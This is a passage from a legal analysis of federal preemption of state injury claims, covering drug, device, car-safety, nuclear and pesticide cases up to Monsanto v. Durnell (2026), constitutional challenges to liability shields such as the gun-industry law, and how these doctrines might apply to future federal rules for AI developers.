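In both cases the Court preserved parallel claims, which are suits for breach of a state duty that matches a federal one. A state may award damages for such a breach because that adds a remedy but no new requirement. A patient can therefore sue if the manufacturer departed from the specifications that the FDA approved. The Riegels argued that theirs was a parallel claim, but too late for the Court to consider it. A patient cannot, however, sue on the ground that the manufacturer deceived the FDA to get its approval, because the Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that punishing fraud on the FDA is the agency's own job.

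### Brand-name and generic drugs

Congress wrote no comparable clause for prescription drugs, so manufacturers have to prove a conflict between federal and state law. Whether they succeed has depended on who controls the label.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a physician assistant injected the antinausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein and some of it reached an artery. The FDA-approved label mentioned the danger of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use an intravenous drip, which is safer. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider the manufacturer's compliance with FDA rules, but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate. Courts usually apply this rule when federal law does not displace the claim. The jury awarded $7.4 million, which the judge reduced because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

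In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it could not have obeyed both Vermont's duty to warn and the FDA's control of the label. The Court disagreed, because an FDA regulation lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, and nothing in the record showed that the FDA would have rejected it.

Two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), two women lost a very similar case. They had taken generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder that studies suggest affects up to 29 percent of long-term users. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original, so the generic makers could not add a warning on their own. They could have asked the FDA for help, but the Court held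 that preemption depends on whether a company can "independently" do what state law demands. It found the claims preempted by a vote of 5 to 4.

The women's doctors had prescribed the brand-name drug, Reglan, but their pharmacists supplied the generic version. If the pharmacists had dispensed Reglan, the women could have sued its maker as Levine did. Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that the distinction would make little sense to the women, but said Congress had created it by regulating the two kinds of manufacturer differently.

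Plaintiffs then tried to get around *Mensing* by attacking the drug's design. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law also displaces design claims that depend on the adequacy of the warnings when they are brought against generic makers. The lower court had suggested that the company could obey both laws by withdrawing the drug. The justices rejected that argument because almost any conflict would disappear if a company could always leave the market.

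### Car safety and savings clauses

A savings clause preserves state law that a federal statute might otherwise displace. The federal car safety statute has both a preemption clause and a savings clause, which says that complying with a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. The savings clause did not save the plaintiff's claim in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

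Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord with no airbag when she hit a tree, and she argued that Honda should have installed one. The Supreme Court agreed that the savings clause took her claim outside the express preemption clause, but held 5 to 4 that a savings clause does not stop ordinary conflict preemption from applying. The Department of Transportation had deliberately phased in airbags and other automatic restraints and allowed manufacturers to choose among several kinds. It wanted a mix of devices on the road to compare their performance, bring down costs and avoid a public backlash. A state duty to put airbags in every such car would have defeated that plan, so her claim was preempted.

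In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the department had again left manufacturers a choice, this time between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt in the inner rear seats of minivans. Thanh Williamson, who wore only a lap belt, died in a collision that family members wearing shoulder belts survived. Mazda relied on *Geier*, but the Court ruled against it unanimously. The department had not required shoulder belts in those seats mainly because it doubted they were worth the cost, and it did not object to manufacturers installing them. The federal government's lawyers told the Court that the suit would not interfere with the rule. Justice Breyer, who had also written *Geier*, pointed out that if a judgment about cost were enough to block a suit, nearly every federal minimum standard would become a maximum.

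A company that wants to use *Geier* must therefore show that the government had a purpose in leaving companies a choice, and that a verdict would frustrate that purpose. Savings clauses also vary in scope. The pesticide statute lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, so a state may ban one, but a separate clause bars states from adding to the federal labeling requirements.

### Punitive damages in a federally controlled field

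Nuclear safety is the standard example of field preemption. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, apart from limited powers that Congress expressly ceded to the states. *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) tested whether that rule barred punitive damages. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium in 1974, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that the federal government's exclusive authority ruled out the award. Punitive damages are meant to change conduct, so the award looked a lot like state regulation of nuclear safety.

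The Court allowed punitive damages by 5 votes to 4, relying on evidence of what Congress had assumed. When Congress set up an insurance and indemnity scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957, it expected victims to sue under state law, and it had created no federal remedy to replace those suits. The majority conceded that exclusive federal regulation was in tension with state damages, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate that tension.

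*Silkwood* still shows that a claim can survive in a field from which Congress has excluded state regulators. The Court has since given less weight to the opinion's most quoted line, that it is hard to believe that Congress would "without comment, remove all means of judicial recourse" for victims. In *Lohr*, Justice Stevens, writing for himself and three others, used it to reject a broad reading of the preemption clause for medical devices. When Ginsburg quoted it in her *Riegel* dissent, Scalia replied that removing recourse is exactly what the clause does.

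### Monsanto v. Durnell

The Court returned to express preemption in June 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued the manufacturer, Monsanto, in Missouri in 2019. The jury found that Roundup should have carried a cancer warning and awarded him $1.25 million. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, the jury rejected his claims of negligence and defective design, so the award depended only on the missing warning.

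The federal pesticide statute, FIFRA, prohibits states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from those required under" the Act. It also bans the sale of "misbranded" pesticides, including those whose labels lack a warning necessary to protect health. Missouri law requires adequate warnings too. The Missouri courts therefore saw no difference between the state and federal duties, and most other courts that had considered Roundup agreed. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024.

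In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Monsanto. The outcome depended on which federal requirement the justices compared with Missouri's. Durnell's claim would be parallel and survive if they used the general duty to include necessary warnings, but not if they used the specific label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved, because his claim would then demand more than the federal requirement did.

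Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared Missouri's requirement with the approved label. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. After registration, EPA regulations require the manufacturer to use that label until the agency approves or orders a change. A manufacturer that disobeys may face civil or criminal penalties, so the approval binds it as a rule would. The EPA first registered Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, in 1974, and since 1991 it had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. It reviewed the question again after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, and reached the same conclusion. Federal law therefore required a label without a cancer warning, and Missouri could not require one. Comparing only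 the general duties would, in Kavanaugh's view, use "far too high a level of generality", because almost any state warning claim would then match the federal standard.

The majority thought that *Riegel* settled the case, since the two preemption clauses are nearly identical and the Court had treated FDA approval of a device as a requirement there. It had more difficulty with *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court's only earlier decision on the FIFRA clause. Farmers had sued Dow because its weedkiller stunted their crops in certain soils, and the Court had held that states may enforce labeling duties equivalent to the federal ones. Kavanaugh distinguished *Bates* because it concerned whether the product worked as promised, which the EPA had not reviewed when it approved the label. The EPA does review safety. He also relied on an example from *Bates*, in which an EPA regulation requires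 the word "CAUTION" on a label and a plaintiff therefore cannot sue over the absence of "DANGER". Kavanaugh treated the approval of one product's label as equivalent to such a regulation.

Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. She relied on a FIFRA provision, absent from the device statute, under which registration is not a defense to "any offense" and is only "prima facie evidence" (evidence that stands unless someone rebuts it) that a label complies. She argued that if an approved label can still be unlawful, the approval cannot be the rule that determines what the label must contain. As an example, she cited a Roundup product whose label the EPA approved in 1999. In 2000 the agency fined Monsanto for misbranding because the label did not warn that the container could leak onto the user. She also pointed out that the *Bates* Court had sent the farmers' case back to the lower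 courts to compare the state and federal duties, which would have been pointless if approval of the label had already ruled out any additional warning.

The majority answered that the provision about registration concerns only the EPA's own enforcement actions and is left over from a time when the government could not refuse to register a pesticide. The government's lawyer had also told the Court that the EPA does not prosecute companies for using the label it approved. The leak case is hard to reconcile with that assurance. But Kavanaugh argued that the result would be the same even if the EPA did bring such a case, because in *Riegel* the FDA's power to withdraw an approval had not made the approval any less binding. Jackson's reading gives the registration provision more effect, and she explains *Bates* better. The majority's strongest argument is that Congress wanted uniform labels, which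 would be hard to maintain if juries in fifty states could each find an approved label inadequate.

Another disagreement shows how much an express clause helps a defendant. Jackson noted that on at least six occasions the EPA had let manufacturers, including a subsidiary of Monsanto's parent company, Bayer, add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval. Monsanto could perhaps have done the same. In a drug case like Levine's, that freedom would have defeated an impossibility defense. Kavanaugh disputed her reading of the regulations but added that it made no difference, because the EPA did not require the warning even if Monsanto was free to add it.

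### Which claims remain

*Durnell* protects the content of a label that the EPA has reviewed for safety, but it does not make pesticide companies immune. The Court said in *Bates* that duties to design a reasonably safe product, test it with due care, manufacture it without defects and honor express warranties are not labeling requirements, and the 2026 majority did not question this. Plaintiffs can also sue if the company left off a warning that the EPA required. Claims about a product's effectiveness survive too, at least where the EPA has not reviewed effectiveness and the state's duty is equivalent to the federal one.

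The value of these claims is less certain. Design claims will face the objection that they are really warning claims, as in *Bartlett*, and the Court did not decide Monsanto's separate argument that federal and state law conflicted. Juries may not favor the remaining theories either. Durnell's jury had rejected them, and in late October 2026 a Missouri jury cleared Monsanto in the first Roundup trial since the ruling. The verdict was unanimous, according to High Plains Journal's *Monsanto wins unanimous jury verdict in first Roundup trial* (2026). Law360's *Monsanto Cleared In Latest Roundup Trial After $90M Ask* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for $10 million to $30 million for each of three people with lymphoma. One trial is weak evidence, but the loss of the warning claim clearly weakens plaintiffs' bargaining position. Gregg Goldfarb, a lawyer who discusses a pending Missouri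 class action in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement*, says that most of the claims there had relied on the failure-to-warn theory.

The ruling also unsettled verdicts that plaintiffs had already won. Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell* reports that in October 2026 the Supreme Court sent back a case in which a California man had won $28 million. Kavanaugh listed several federal statutes with similar labeling clauses, and the law firm Dechert expects his reasoning to apply to other industries, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods.

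### The fading presumption against preemption

Courts used to begin these cases with a presumption that favored the plaintiff. In *Lohr* the Court presumed that Congress "does not cavalierly pre-empt state-law causes of action", especially on health and safety, which states have traditionally regulated. In *Bates* it added that if a preemption clause has more than one plausible reading, courts should ordinarily choose the one that preserves state law.

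The presumption has since lost much of its force. Scalia's majority opinion in *Riegel* did not apply it, and Ginsburg objected in dissent that it should have. In *Mensing*, four justices went further and argued that, under the wording of the Supremacy Clause, courts should not strain to reconcile state law with federal law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court said that it applies no presumption when Congress has written an express preemption clause, and looks to the clause's plain wording. The *Durnell* majority never mentioned the presumption, even though it was interpreting the same clause as in *Bates*.

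The presumption against preemption may still help a plaintiff when a federal statute has no express preemption clause and a company argues that state law conflicts with a federal purpose. When there is an express clause, the outcome will probably depend on its text. This does not always favor companies, because a court that reads the clause closely may find that it covers less than its drafters intended.

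### Predicting the outcome

Preemption is most likely where a federal agency has reviewed the specific safety question in the lawsuit and Congress has expressly barred additional state requirements. Both were true of Riegel's catheter and of Roundup's label. Lohr's suit faced an express clause, but the FDA had not reviewed the safety of her pacemaker lead. The FDA had reviewed the label on Levine's drug, but there was no express clause and the company remained free to improve the warning. Without an express clause, a defendant usually needs a federal rule as strict as the one requiring generic drugs to copy the brand-name label, or a deliberate federal policy like the phased introduction of airbags.

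Congress can also displace tort claims without agency review if the statute is clear enough. In the cigarette statute, Congress itself specified the warning and barred states from adding to it. The vaccine statute in *Bruesewitz* barred design claims directly. Some AI bills also have preemption clauses, whose effect will depend on their wording.

A federal law that only requires disclosure gives a company a much weaker defense. Suppose Congress only required AI developers to publish their safety plans. A jury later finds a developer negligent for releasing a model without testing for a known danger. The developer could have published its plan and also run the test, so it could have obeyed both laws. No official had decided that the test was unnecessary. The developer's position would resemble Medtronic's in *Lohr*, where the government had let a product onto the market without judging whether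 it was safe.

The developer's best argument, based on *Geier*, would be that Congress chose disclosure in order to leave companies free to decide how to test, and that a jury's verdict would take this freedom away. *Williamson* makes this argument difficult, because a choice that federal law leaves open displaces state law only if preserving the choice was an important federal aim. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) is a further obstacle. The Coast Guard had studied whether to require guards on boat propellers and decided against it, but the Court unanimously allowed a suit over a missing guard, because declining to require guards did not bar anyone else from requiring them. The developer would need clear evidence, in the statute or an agency's explanation of its rules, that the government wanted to prevent such verdicts.

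Voluntary testing is weaker still as a ground for preemption. If a government body tests a developer's model and finds no serious danger, that result is useful evidence that the developer took reasonable care. But because the developer did not have to submit the model and remains free to add safeguards afterward, there is no federal "requirement" for a state duty to contradict. Under a licensing system, where an agency had to approve a model's safeguards before release and the developer could not change them without permission, a court might well treat the approval like the one in *Riegel*, provided that Congress had included a similar preemption clause. A developer that wants this defense would have to accept the kind of federal control that pesticide and device manufacturers do.

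A president cannot create the missing requirement by executive order alone. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and "Laws of the United States" priority over state law, and a president cannot make a law without Congress. Agency regulations can displace state law because Congress has given agencies the power to issue them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

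Under *Wyeth v. Levine*, an official statement carries little weight without such authority. In 2006 the FDA had declared, in the introduction to a regulation, that state failure-to-warn suits interfered with its work. The Court gave this declaration no deference because it did not have the force of law, the agency had not invited public comment on it, and it reversed the FDA's longstanding position without a reasoned explanation. An executive order declaring that state tort law hinders AI development would have even less legal support if no federal statute regulated AI safety, since the FDA at least had a drug statute to administer.

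An executive order that rests on a statute can displace state law. In *Old Dominion Branch v. Austin* (1974), the Court held that an executive order on labor relations in the federal workforce, which Congress had given the president power to regulate, could displace state libel law. Without such a statute, a president can still direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court or ask agencies to use their existing powers. But a judge hearing an injury claim would still have to find a valid federal law that displaces the claim before ruling it preempted. Some justices might be stricter. Thomas joined the *Durnell* majority in full but wrote separately to question whether even an agency's regulations are "Laws" under the Supremacy Clause.

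## Can Congress abolish state injury claims?

In cases like *Durnell*, the parties argue about how much state law Congress displaced. Some plaintiffs have gone further and argued that Congress had no power to displace their claims at all. Since valid federal law overrides state constitutions, these plaintiffs have to rely on the US Constitution. They have mainly argued that a shield denies them due process or equal protection, does not regulate interstate commerce, intrudes on powers the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or takes a claim they already owned. Courts have repeatedly rejected all four arguments, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether due process allows a legislature to abolish an injury claim and offer nothing in return.

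### The question left open in 1917

Jacob White, a night watchman for the New York Central railroad, died in an accident at work in September 1914. New York had recently adopted workers' compensation, and the state commission awarded benefits to his widow. The railroad argued that the law violated due process because it made employers pay even when they were not at fault and took away employees' right to sue for full damages.

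The U.S. Supreme Court upheld New York's workers' compensation law in *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917). Justice Pitney reasoned that nobody has a vested right to keep a legal rule unchanged, so legislatures may revise employer liability rules. Both sides also gained something under the new law. Workers lost the chance of a large verdict but no longer had to prove negligence, and employers lost their old defenses but faced smaller, more predictable payments. According to the official summary of the decision, a state may set the common-law rules aside entirely, "at least if some reasonably just substitute be provided."

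Pitney doubted that a state could abolish every right to sue without putting something adequate in its place. He did not have to decide the question because New York had provided a substitute.

The Court came closer to an answer in *Silver v. Silver* (1929). Connecticut had barred passengers who rode for free from suing the driver for ordinary negligence and had given them nothing in exchange. The Court upheld the statute and remarked that the Constitution allows legislatures to abolish old common-law rights for a permissible purpose. But passengers could still sue a driver who injured them intentionally or recklessly, so Connecticut had not abolished the whole claim.

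### The nuclear liability limit

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 raised the question more directly by limiting total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Congress set the limit because private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage, and power companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. In the 1970s, people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas asked a federal court to strike down the limit. The trial judge held it unconstitutional because, in his view, the amount had no rational relation to the harm an accident might do, the limit encouraged carelessness, and victims received nothing adequate in return for their lost claims.

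The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the trial judge and upheld the Price-Anderson Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Env. Study Group* (1978). No nuclear accident had happened, and three justices thought the case did not belong in federal court. ELR's commentary *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) described the Court as getting around the limits on standing (the rules on who may sue) so that it could uphold the Act.

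Chief Justice Burger treated the limit as an ordinary economic regulation, so the plaintiffs had to show that it was arbitrary or irrational. He conceded that any figure would be arbitrary in the sense that nobody could calculate the right one. But Congress could reasonably conclude that an accident exceeding the limit was very unlikely, and it had promised to "take whatever action is deemed necessary" if one occurred. He also rejected the argument that the limit would encourage carelessness, because federal regulators still had to license every plant and a utility whose reactor failed would itself suffer enormous losses. The equal protection claim failed because Congress had a rational basis for treating nuclear accidents differently from others.

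On the question from *White*, Burger wrote that it was "not at all clear" that due process requires a substitute remedy. He did not decide the question, because the Act provided one. The Act assured victims of a large fund and required the companies to give up most of their defenses in a major accident, so victims would not need to prove negligence. Without the Act, victims would have had an unlimited claim against a utility that might be unable to pay it.

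This reasoning leaves challengers few arguments, but it depends partly on features that other shields lack. Courts would still apply rational-basis review to a statute that abolished claims without a fund, but they could not uphold it on the ground that victims had received a fair exchange.

Later statements from the justices differ on how far the Constitution limits a legislature's power to abolish injury claims. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), a parolee had murdered a 15-year-old girl, and her family challenged a state law that made parole officials immune. The Court unanimously ruled against the family, saying that the federal interest extended "perhaps" to protecting people from wholly arbitrary or irrational state action. In another case that year, Justice Marshall wrote separately that legislatures have limited power to abolish "core" common-law rights without a compelling need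 or a reasonable alternative. In 1985 the Court dismissed a challenge to California's medical malpractice law, and Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the Court had not resolved whether a law that takes away a remedy must provide a substitute.

### Gustafson v. Springfield

The most serious recent challenge to a federal shield law relied on the other structural parts of the Constitution. It arose from the death of thirteen-year-old J.R. Gustafson, who was visiting a house in Mt. Pleasant, Pennsylvania, with a fourteen-year-old friend on March 20, 2016. The friend picked up a semiautomatic handgun, believed it was unloaded because its magazine was out, and pulled the trigger. A round still in the chamber killed J.R. The friend admitted to involuntary manslaughter in juvenile court.

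J.R.'s parents sued Springfield Armory, which made the gun, and the store that sold it, alleging a defective design and inadequate warnings. In January 2019, the trial court dismissed the suit under the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, the federal law that shields the gun industry. In September 2020, three judges of the Pennsylvania Superior Court, an intermediate appeals court, agreed that the Act covered the suit but held the Act unconstitutional because it exceeded Congress's power over commerce and violated the Tenth Amendment.

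The Superior Court withdrew that ruling and reheard the case with nine judges. In August 2022 they divided four ways.

| Judges | Does the Act bar the suit? | Is the Act constitutional? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No | Revive the suit |
| 1 | No | No | Revive the suit |
| 1 | No | Yes | Revive the suit |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Dismiss the suit |

The parents won by 5 votes to 4, although seven judges thought the Act barred the suit and five thought the Act was valid. The companies asked the court to correct the result because a majority had sided with them on each question. The court refused, explaining that the judges had agreed only on the outcome and that none of their reasoning was binding.

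The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed on March 31, 2025. Justice Mundy (2025) wrote for all six participating justices in *Gustafson, M. v. Springfield, Inc., Aplt*. The court first held that the Act covered the suit even though nobody meant to fire the gun, because the friend chose to pull the trigger and his conduct amounted to a crime. It then rejected both constitutional objections. The parents had also made due process and equal protection arguments, which the trial court rejected and the state supreme court did not agree to review.

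### Does a bar on lawsuits regulate commerce?

Congress may regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce. Courts ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for finding that effect. The U.S. Supreme Court has occasionally struck down federal statutes for exceeding this power, including a ban on carrying guns near schools (*United States v. Lopez*, 1995) and a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence (*United States v. Morrison*, 2000).

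The 2020 Superior Court panel reasoned that Congress had nothing to regulate because there was no commercial activity between the Gustafsons and the gun industry when J.R. died. That was the wrong relationship to examine, because Congress was protecting the business of making and selling guns, and a verdict for a bystander costs the manufacturer as much as a verdict for a customer.

Mundy focused on the industry. An Illinois company had made the gun, a Pennsylvania store had sold it, and Congress could reasonably conclude that lawsuits imposed costs on such businesses. The Act also has a limit that the statutes in *Lopez* and *Morrison* lacked, because it protects only companies engaged in interstate or foreign commerce, and only for products that have moved in such commerce. The parents compared the Act to the requirement to buy health insurance, which five justices in 2012 thought the Commerce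 Clause could not support. Mundy replied that the insurance rule forced people into a market, while the Act applies only after a product has been sold or shipped.

### Judge-made law and the Tenth Amendment

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Its main practical effect is the anticommandeering rule, under which Congress may not order a state to make or enforce regulations. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court extended the rule to prohibitions and struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. Congress can still displace state law, but only by regulating private parties, for instance by giving companies a right to do business free of certain state rules.

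On that test the gun shield looks like ordinary preemption. Pennsylvania's legislature and courts can recognize any claim they like, but federal law bars some of those claims against gun companies. State judges must dismiss the barred suits because the Supremacy Clause requires them to follow federal law. According to Mundy, the Act gives manufacturers and sellers a federal right to do business subject only to the suits that Congress allows.

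The Gustafsons made a more original argument, based on the predicate exception for knowing violations of statutes. In *Reply Brief of Petitioners*, their lawyers, Peck, Lowy and colleagues (2025), asked the U.S. Supreme Court to imagine two people who suffer identical injuries in different states and sue the same gun maker over the same conduct. The suit fails in the state whose courts had declared the conduct unlawful, but goes ahead in the state whose legislature had passed a statute against it. They argued that Congress had not reduced the burden of litigation on commerce, and had only told states which branch of government must write their tort law. They compared this to Congress's requirement, as a condition of statehood, that Oklahoma not move its capital until 1913, which the Court struck down in 1911.

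Mundy answered that the Act displaces tort claims whether a court or a legislature created them. This is only partly right. A state cannot escape the shield by copying its general negligence law into a code, as *Ileto v. Glock* shows, but its legislature can escape it by passing a specific law like New York's section 898. A state court could not do so by announcing the same duty on its own authority, so the exception does favor legislatures.

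That still does not amount to commandeering. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exception gives states more room than a complete bar would. If Congress may displace all of these claims, it is hard to see why sparing some should make the law invalid. The parents' lawyers replied that the government had offered no example of a federal law that excluded one branch of a state's government in this way. The boat-safety statute in *Sprietsma* comes close, though in reverse. The Supreme Court read its preemption clause to displace state statutes and regulations but not common-law claims.

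The parents also conceded in their brief that Congress could have capped damages, moved liability to the federal government, restricted the types of damages or set a deadline for suits. A ruling in their favor might therefore have affected only the gun shield, or other shields with a similar exception.

The government and the gun companies opposed review, mainly because the lower courts did not disagree with one another. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2025) for December 15 records that the justices declined to hear the case, No. 25-120, with no noted dissents. The denial ended the Gustafsons' suit.

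### Guns, rental cars and small aircraft

Sauer and colleagues list six decisions before the Pennsylvania ruling, from federal appeals courts and the highest courts of Alaska, Illinois, Missouri and the District of Columbia, that upheld the gun shield against the objections raised in each case. *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008) was the first appeals court ruling on the Commerce Clause question. The Second Circuit thought the gun industry was indisputably interstate and that Congress had rationally perceived a threat to the industry. It also found no commandeering, because the Act imposes no affirmative duty on any branch of state government. The city also argued that the shield violated the First Amendment right to petition the government, which includes access to courts. The court rejected this argument because the Act protects certain defendants from certain suits and does not close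 the courts in general.

This agreement is somewhat less impressive than the number of cases suggests, because the Illinois court largely adopted the Second Circuit's reasoning and most of the decisions predate *Murphy*. Still, judges with quite different views of guns have reached the same conclusion, often in very sympathetic cases. In Missouri, a mother phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and she used it to kill her father. The Missouri Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) and dismissed the mother's negligence claim, but it let her sue for negligent entrustment, which the Act permits.

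The Graves Amendment, which shields car-rental companies, has a similar record. Some states used to hold a car's owner liable for the driver's negligence even if the owner had done nothing wrong. In 2005 Congress barred such claims against companies that rent or lease vehicles, though a company remains liable for its own negligence. A New York trial judge held in 2006 that Congress had exceeded its commerce power, but an appeals court reversed two years later. In *Garcia v. Vanguard Car Rental* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the law, reasoning that renting cars is plainly commercial and that liability costs affect the national rental market. The Connecticut Supreme Court upheld it too in *Rodriguez v. Testa* (2010).

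Challenges to the 18-year deadline for suits over small aircraft have mainly argued that it is unfair to victims. In *Lyon v. Agusta* (2001), families sued after Congress passed the deadline over a fatal helicopter crash that had happened before. The manufacturer invoked the deadline, and a federal appeals court rejected the families' due process and equal protection arguments against it. The court held that Congress had a rational reason to relieve manufacturers of indefinite liability for old aircraft and that the families had no vested right to the earlier rules.

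### Claims that already exist

The strongest objection on fairness grounds, illustrated by *Lyon*, is that a shield can take away a claim someone already has, perhaps after years of litigation. People injured after the shield takes effect never had a claim to lose. The gun-industry shield went further than the aircraft statute, because Congress ordered courts to dismiss pending suits.

The plaintiffs in *Ileto v. Glock* were in that position. In 1999 a white supremacist shot five people at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and then murdered Joseph Ileto, a postal worker. Victims and Ileto's family sued the companies that made and distributed the guns, and in 2003 a federal appeals court allowed part of the case to proceed. Congress passed the shield two years later, and the same appeals court then ruled that it barred most of the claims.

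The plaintiffs in *Ileto* argued that Congress had taken their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. A legal claim is property for some purposes. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Illinois could not extinguish a worker's discrimination claim merely because state officials had missed a deadline for holding a conference on it. But the Court added that a state may create new immunities or eliminate a type of claim altogether. The appeals court in *Ileto* followed the usual rule that a claim becomes a vested property right only when the plaintiff has a final judgment that no court can review.

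In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order federal courts to reopen cases they have finally decided. Before a final decision, courts generally apply the law as it stands, even if Congress changed it during the case. The Second Circuit relied on a related principle in *City of New York*, finding that Congress had not usurped the judges' role because it had changed the governing law and left them to apply it.

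The rule that a claim vests only at final judgment is easy to apply, but it is hard to defend completely because an injured person can settle a claim for money long before judgment, and the claim often passes to the person's heirs. Judge Berzon, dissenting in part in *Ileto*, thought that wiping out existing claims without any substitute raised a serious constitutional question, and she would have read the Act narrowly to avoid it. Most courts have not shared her concern. Congress can easily avoid the issue by protecting companies only against claims for future injuries, or by exempting suits already on file, as it did in the aircraft statute.

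### The case for a right to redress

The legal scholar John Goldberg gives the fullest argument for a different answer to the question from *White* in *The Constitutional Status of Tort Law* (2005). He argues that due process includes a right to a body of law through which people can seek redress from those who wrong them. He relies largely on historical evidence that English lawyers read Magna Carta as a promise of legal remedies, and that William Blackstone, whose treatise strongly influenced the American founders, treated the redress of private wrongs as one of government's basic duties. In his view, *White* reflects an older understanding that later courts forgot when they began to see tort law as just another way of distributing losses.

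Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky develop the underlying theory in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). The state forbids victims to retaliate against people who injure them, so it owes them a lawful alternative. Tort law provides one by letting victims call wrongdoers to account in court. Under this theory, a legislature could still revise tort law extensively, for example by changing a standard of care, but it would need a much better justification for leaving victims of serious wrongdoing with no recourse.

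The theory explains why a victim can lose something when a fund of the same value replaces a tort claim, a loss that *Duke Power* does not account for. The claim is more than an economic benefit because many plaintiffs also want a company to answer for what it did, and a payment from a fund does not achieve that.

Courts have not adopted it, and I would not expect them to do so soon.

The Supreme Court has said for more than a century that nobody has a vested right in a common-law rule. Since the 1930s, when it abandoned a line of cases that had struck down wage and hour laws, it has avoided using due process to second-guess economic legislation. A right to redress would give judges back some of the power they gave up then, and they would have to decide which claims are essential. During the 1930s, for instance, many states abolished suits for breach of a promise to marry, usually without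 a substitute, and few people would now call that unconstitutional. The theory also fits poorly with *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), where the Court held that due process generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private violence.

The argument still has some potential because the Court has recently looked to history and tradition when deciding which unwritten rights the Constitution protects, and a right to legal redress has older roots than many others. But few litigants have raised the argument before the Court, and the petition in *Gustafson* raised only commerce and federalism.

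### How likely a federal shield is to fall

Courts are very unlikely to hold a federal shield for a product sold nationwide unconstitutional on its face. The Commerce Clause objection is weak if the statute covers businesses and products in interstate commerce. The strength of the Tenth Amendment objection depends mostly on how the statute is drafted. Congress can bar a type of claim against private companies, but a statute that ordered state legislatures not to pass liability laws would invite a challenge under *Murphy*. The equal protection objection adds little, because courts usually require only a rational reason for favoring an industry.

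The question from *White* would matter most if Congress barred all bodily injury claims against an industry, even for recklessness, and created no compensation fund. No existing shield goes that far. Nuclear accident victims have a fund, the aircraft shield applies only after 18 years, and people hit by a rental car can sue the driver. The gun shield comes closest because it creates no fund, but it has exceptions and leaves the shooter liable, even if few can pay.

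A total bar would be even more vulnerable if it ended suits that victims had already filed. The victims would probably still lose under current law, given Burger's doubts in *Duke Power* and courts' deference to economic legislation, but they would have the best case yet for asking the Supreme Court to answer the question. A federal AI shield would avoid most of this risk if it applied only to future injuries and either preserved claims for serious misconduct or compensated victims in another way.

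## State shields and the constitutional right to a remedy

Most state constitutions guarantee a remedy for injury, which gives people challenging a state shield an argument that does not work against a federal one. Several state supreme courts have struck down liability limits on that ground, but others have read almost the same words as placing no limit on the legislature.

### From Magna Carta to the state constitutions

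In Magna Carta, English barons made the king promise not to sell, deny or delay justice. The royal courts charged for the writs that started a lawsuit, and the more expensive writs worked faster. According to *The Constitutional Right to a Remedy* (2003), a lecture by Phillips, then chief justice of Texas, the barons also had a commercial motive, because their own courts were losing business to the king's.

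The modern wording comes from the English judge Sir Edward Coke. In a commentary published in 1641, after his death, he wrote that a subject injured by anyone in goods, lands or person "may take his remedy by the course of the law". This turned a promise about royal courts into a principle about private wrongs. In the 1760s Blackstone justified the principle by arguing that rights to personal security, liberty and property are worth little without a way to enforce them.

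Neither writer thought judges could overrule Parliament. The American colonists distrusted Parliament as well as the king, and Delaware and Pennsylvania put versions of the guarantee into their constitutions in 1776. The US Senate rejected a similar amendment to the federal Constitution in 1789.

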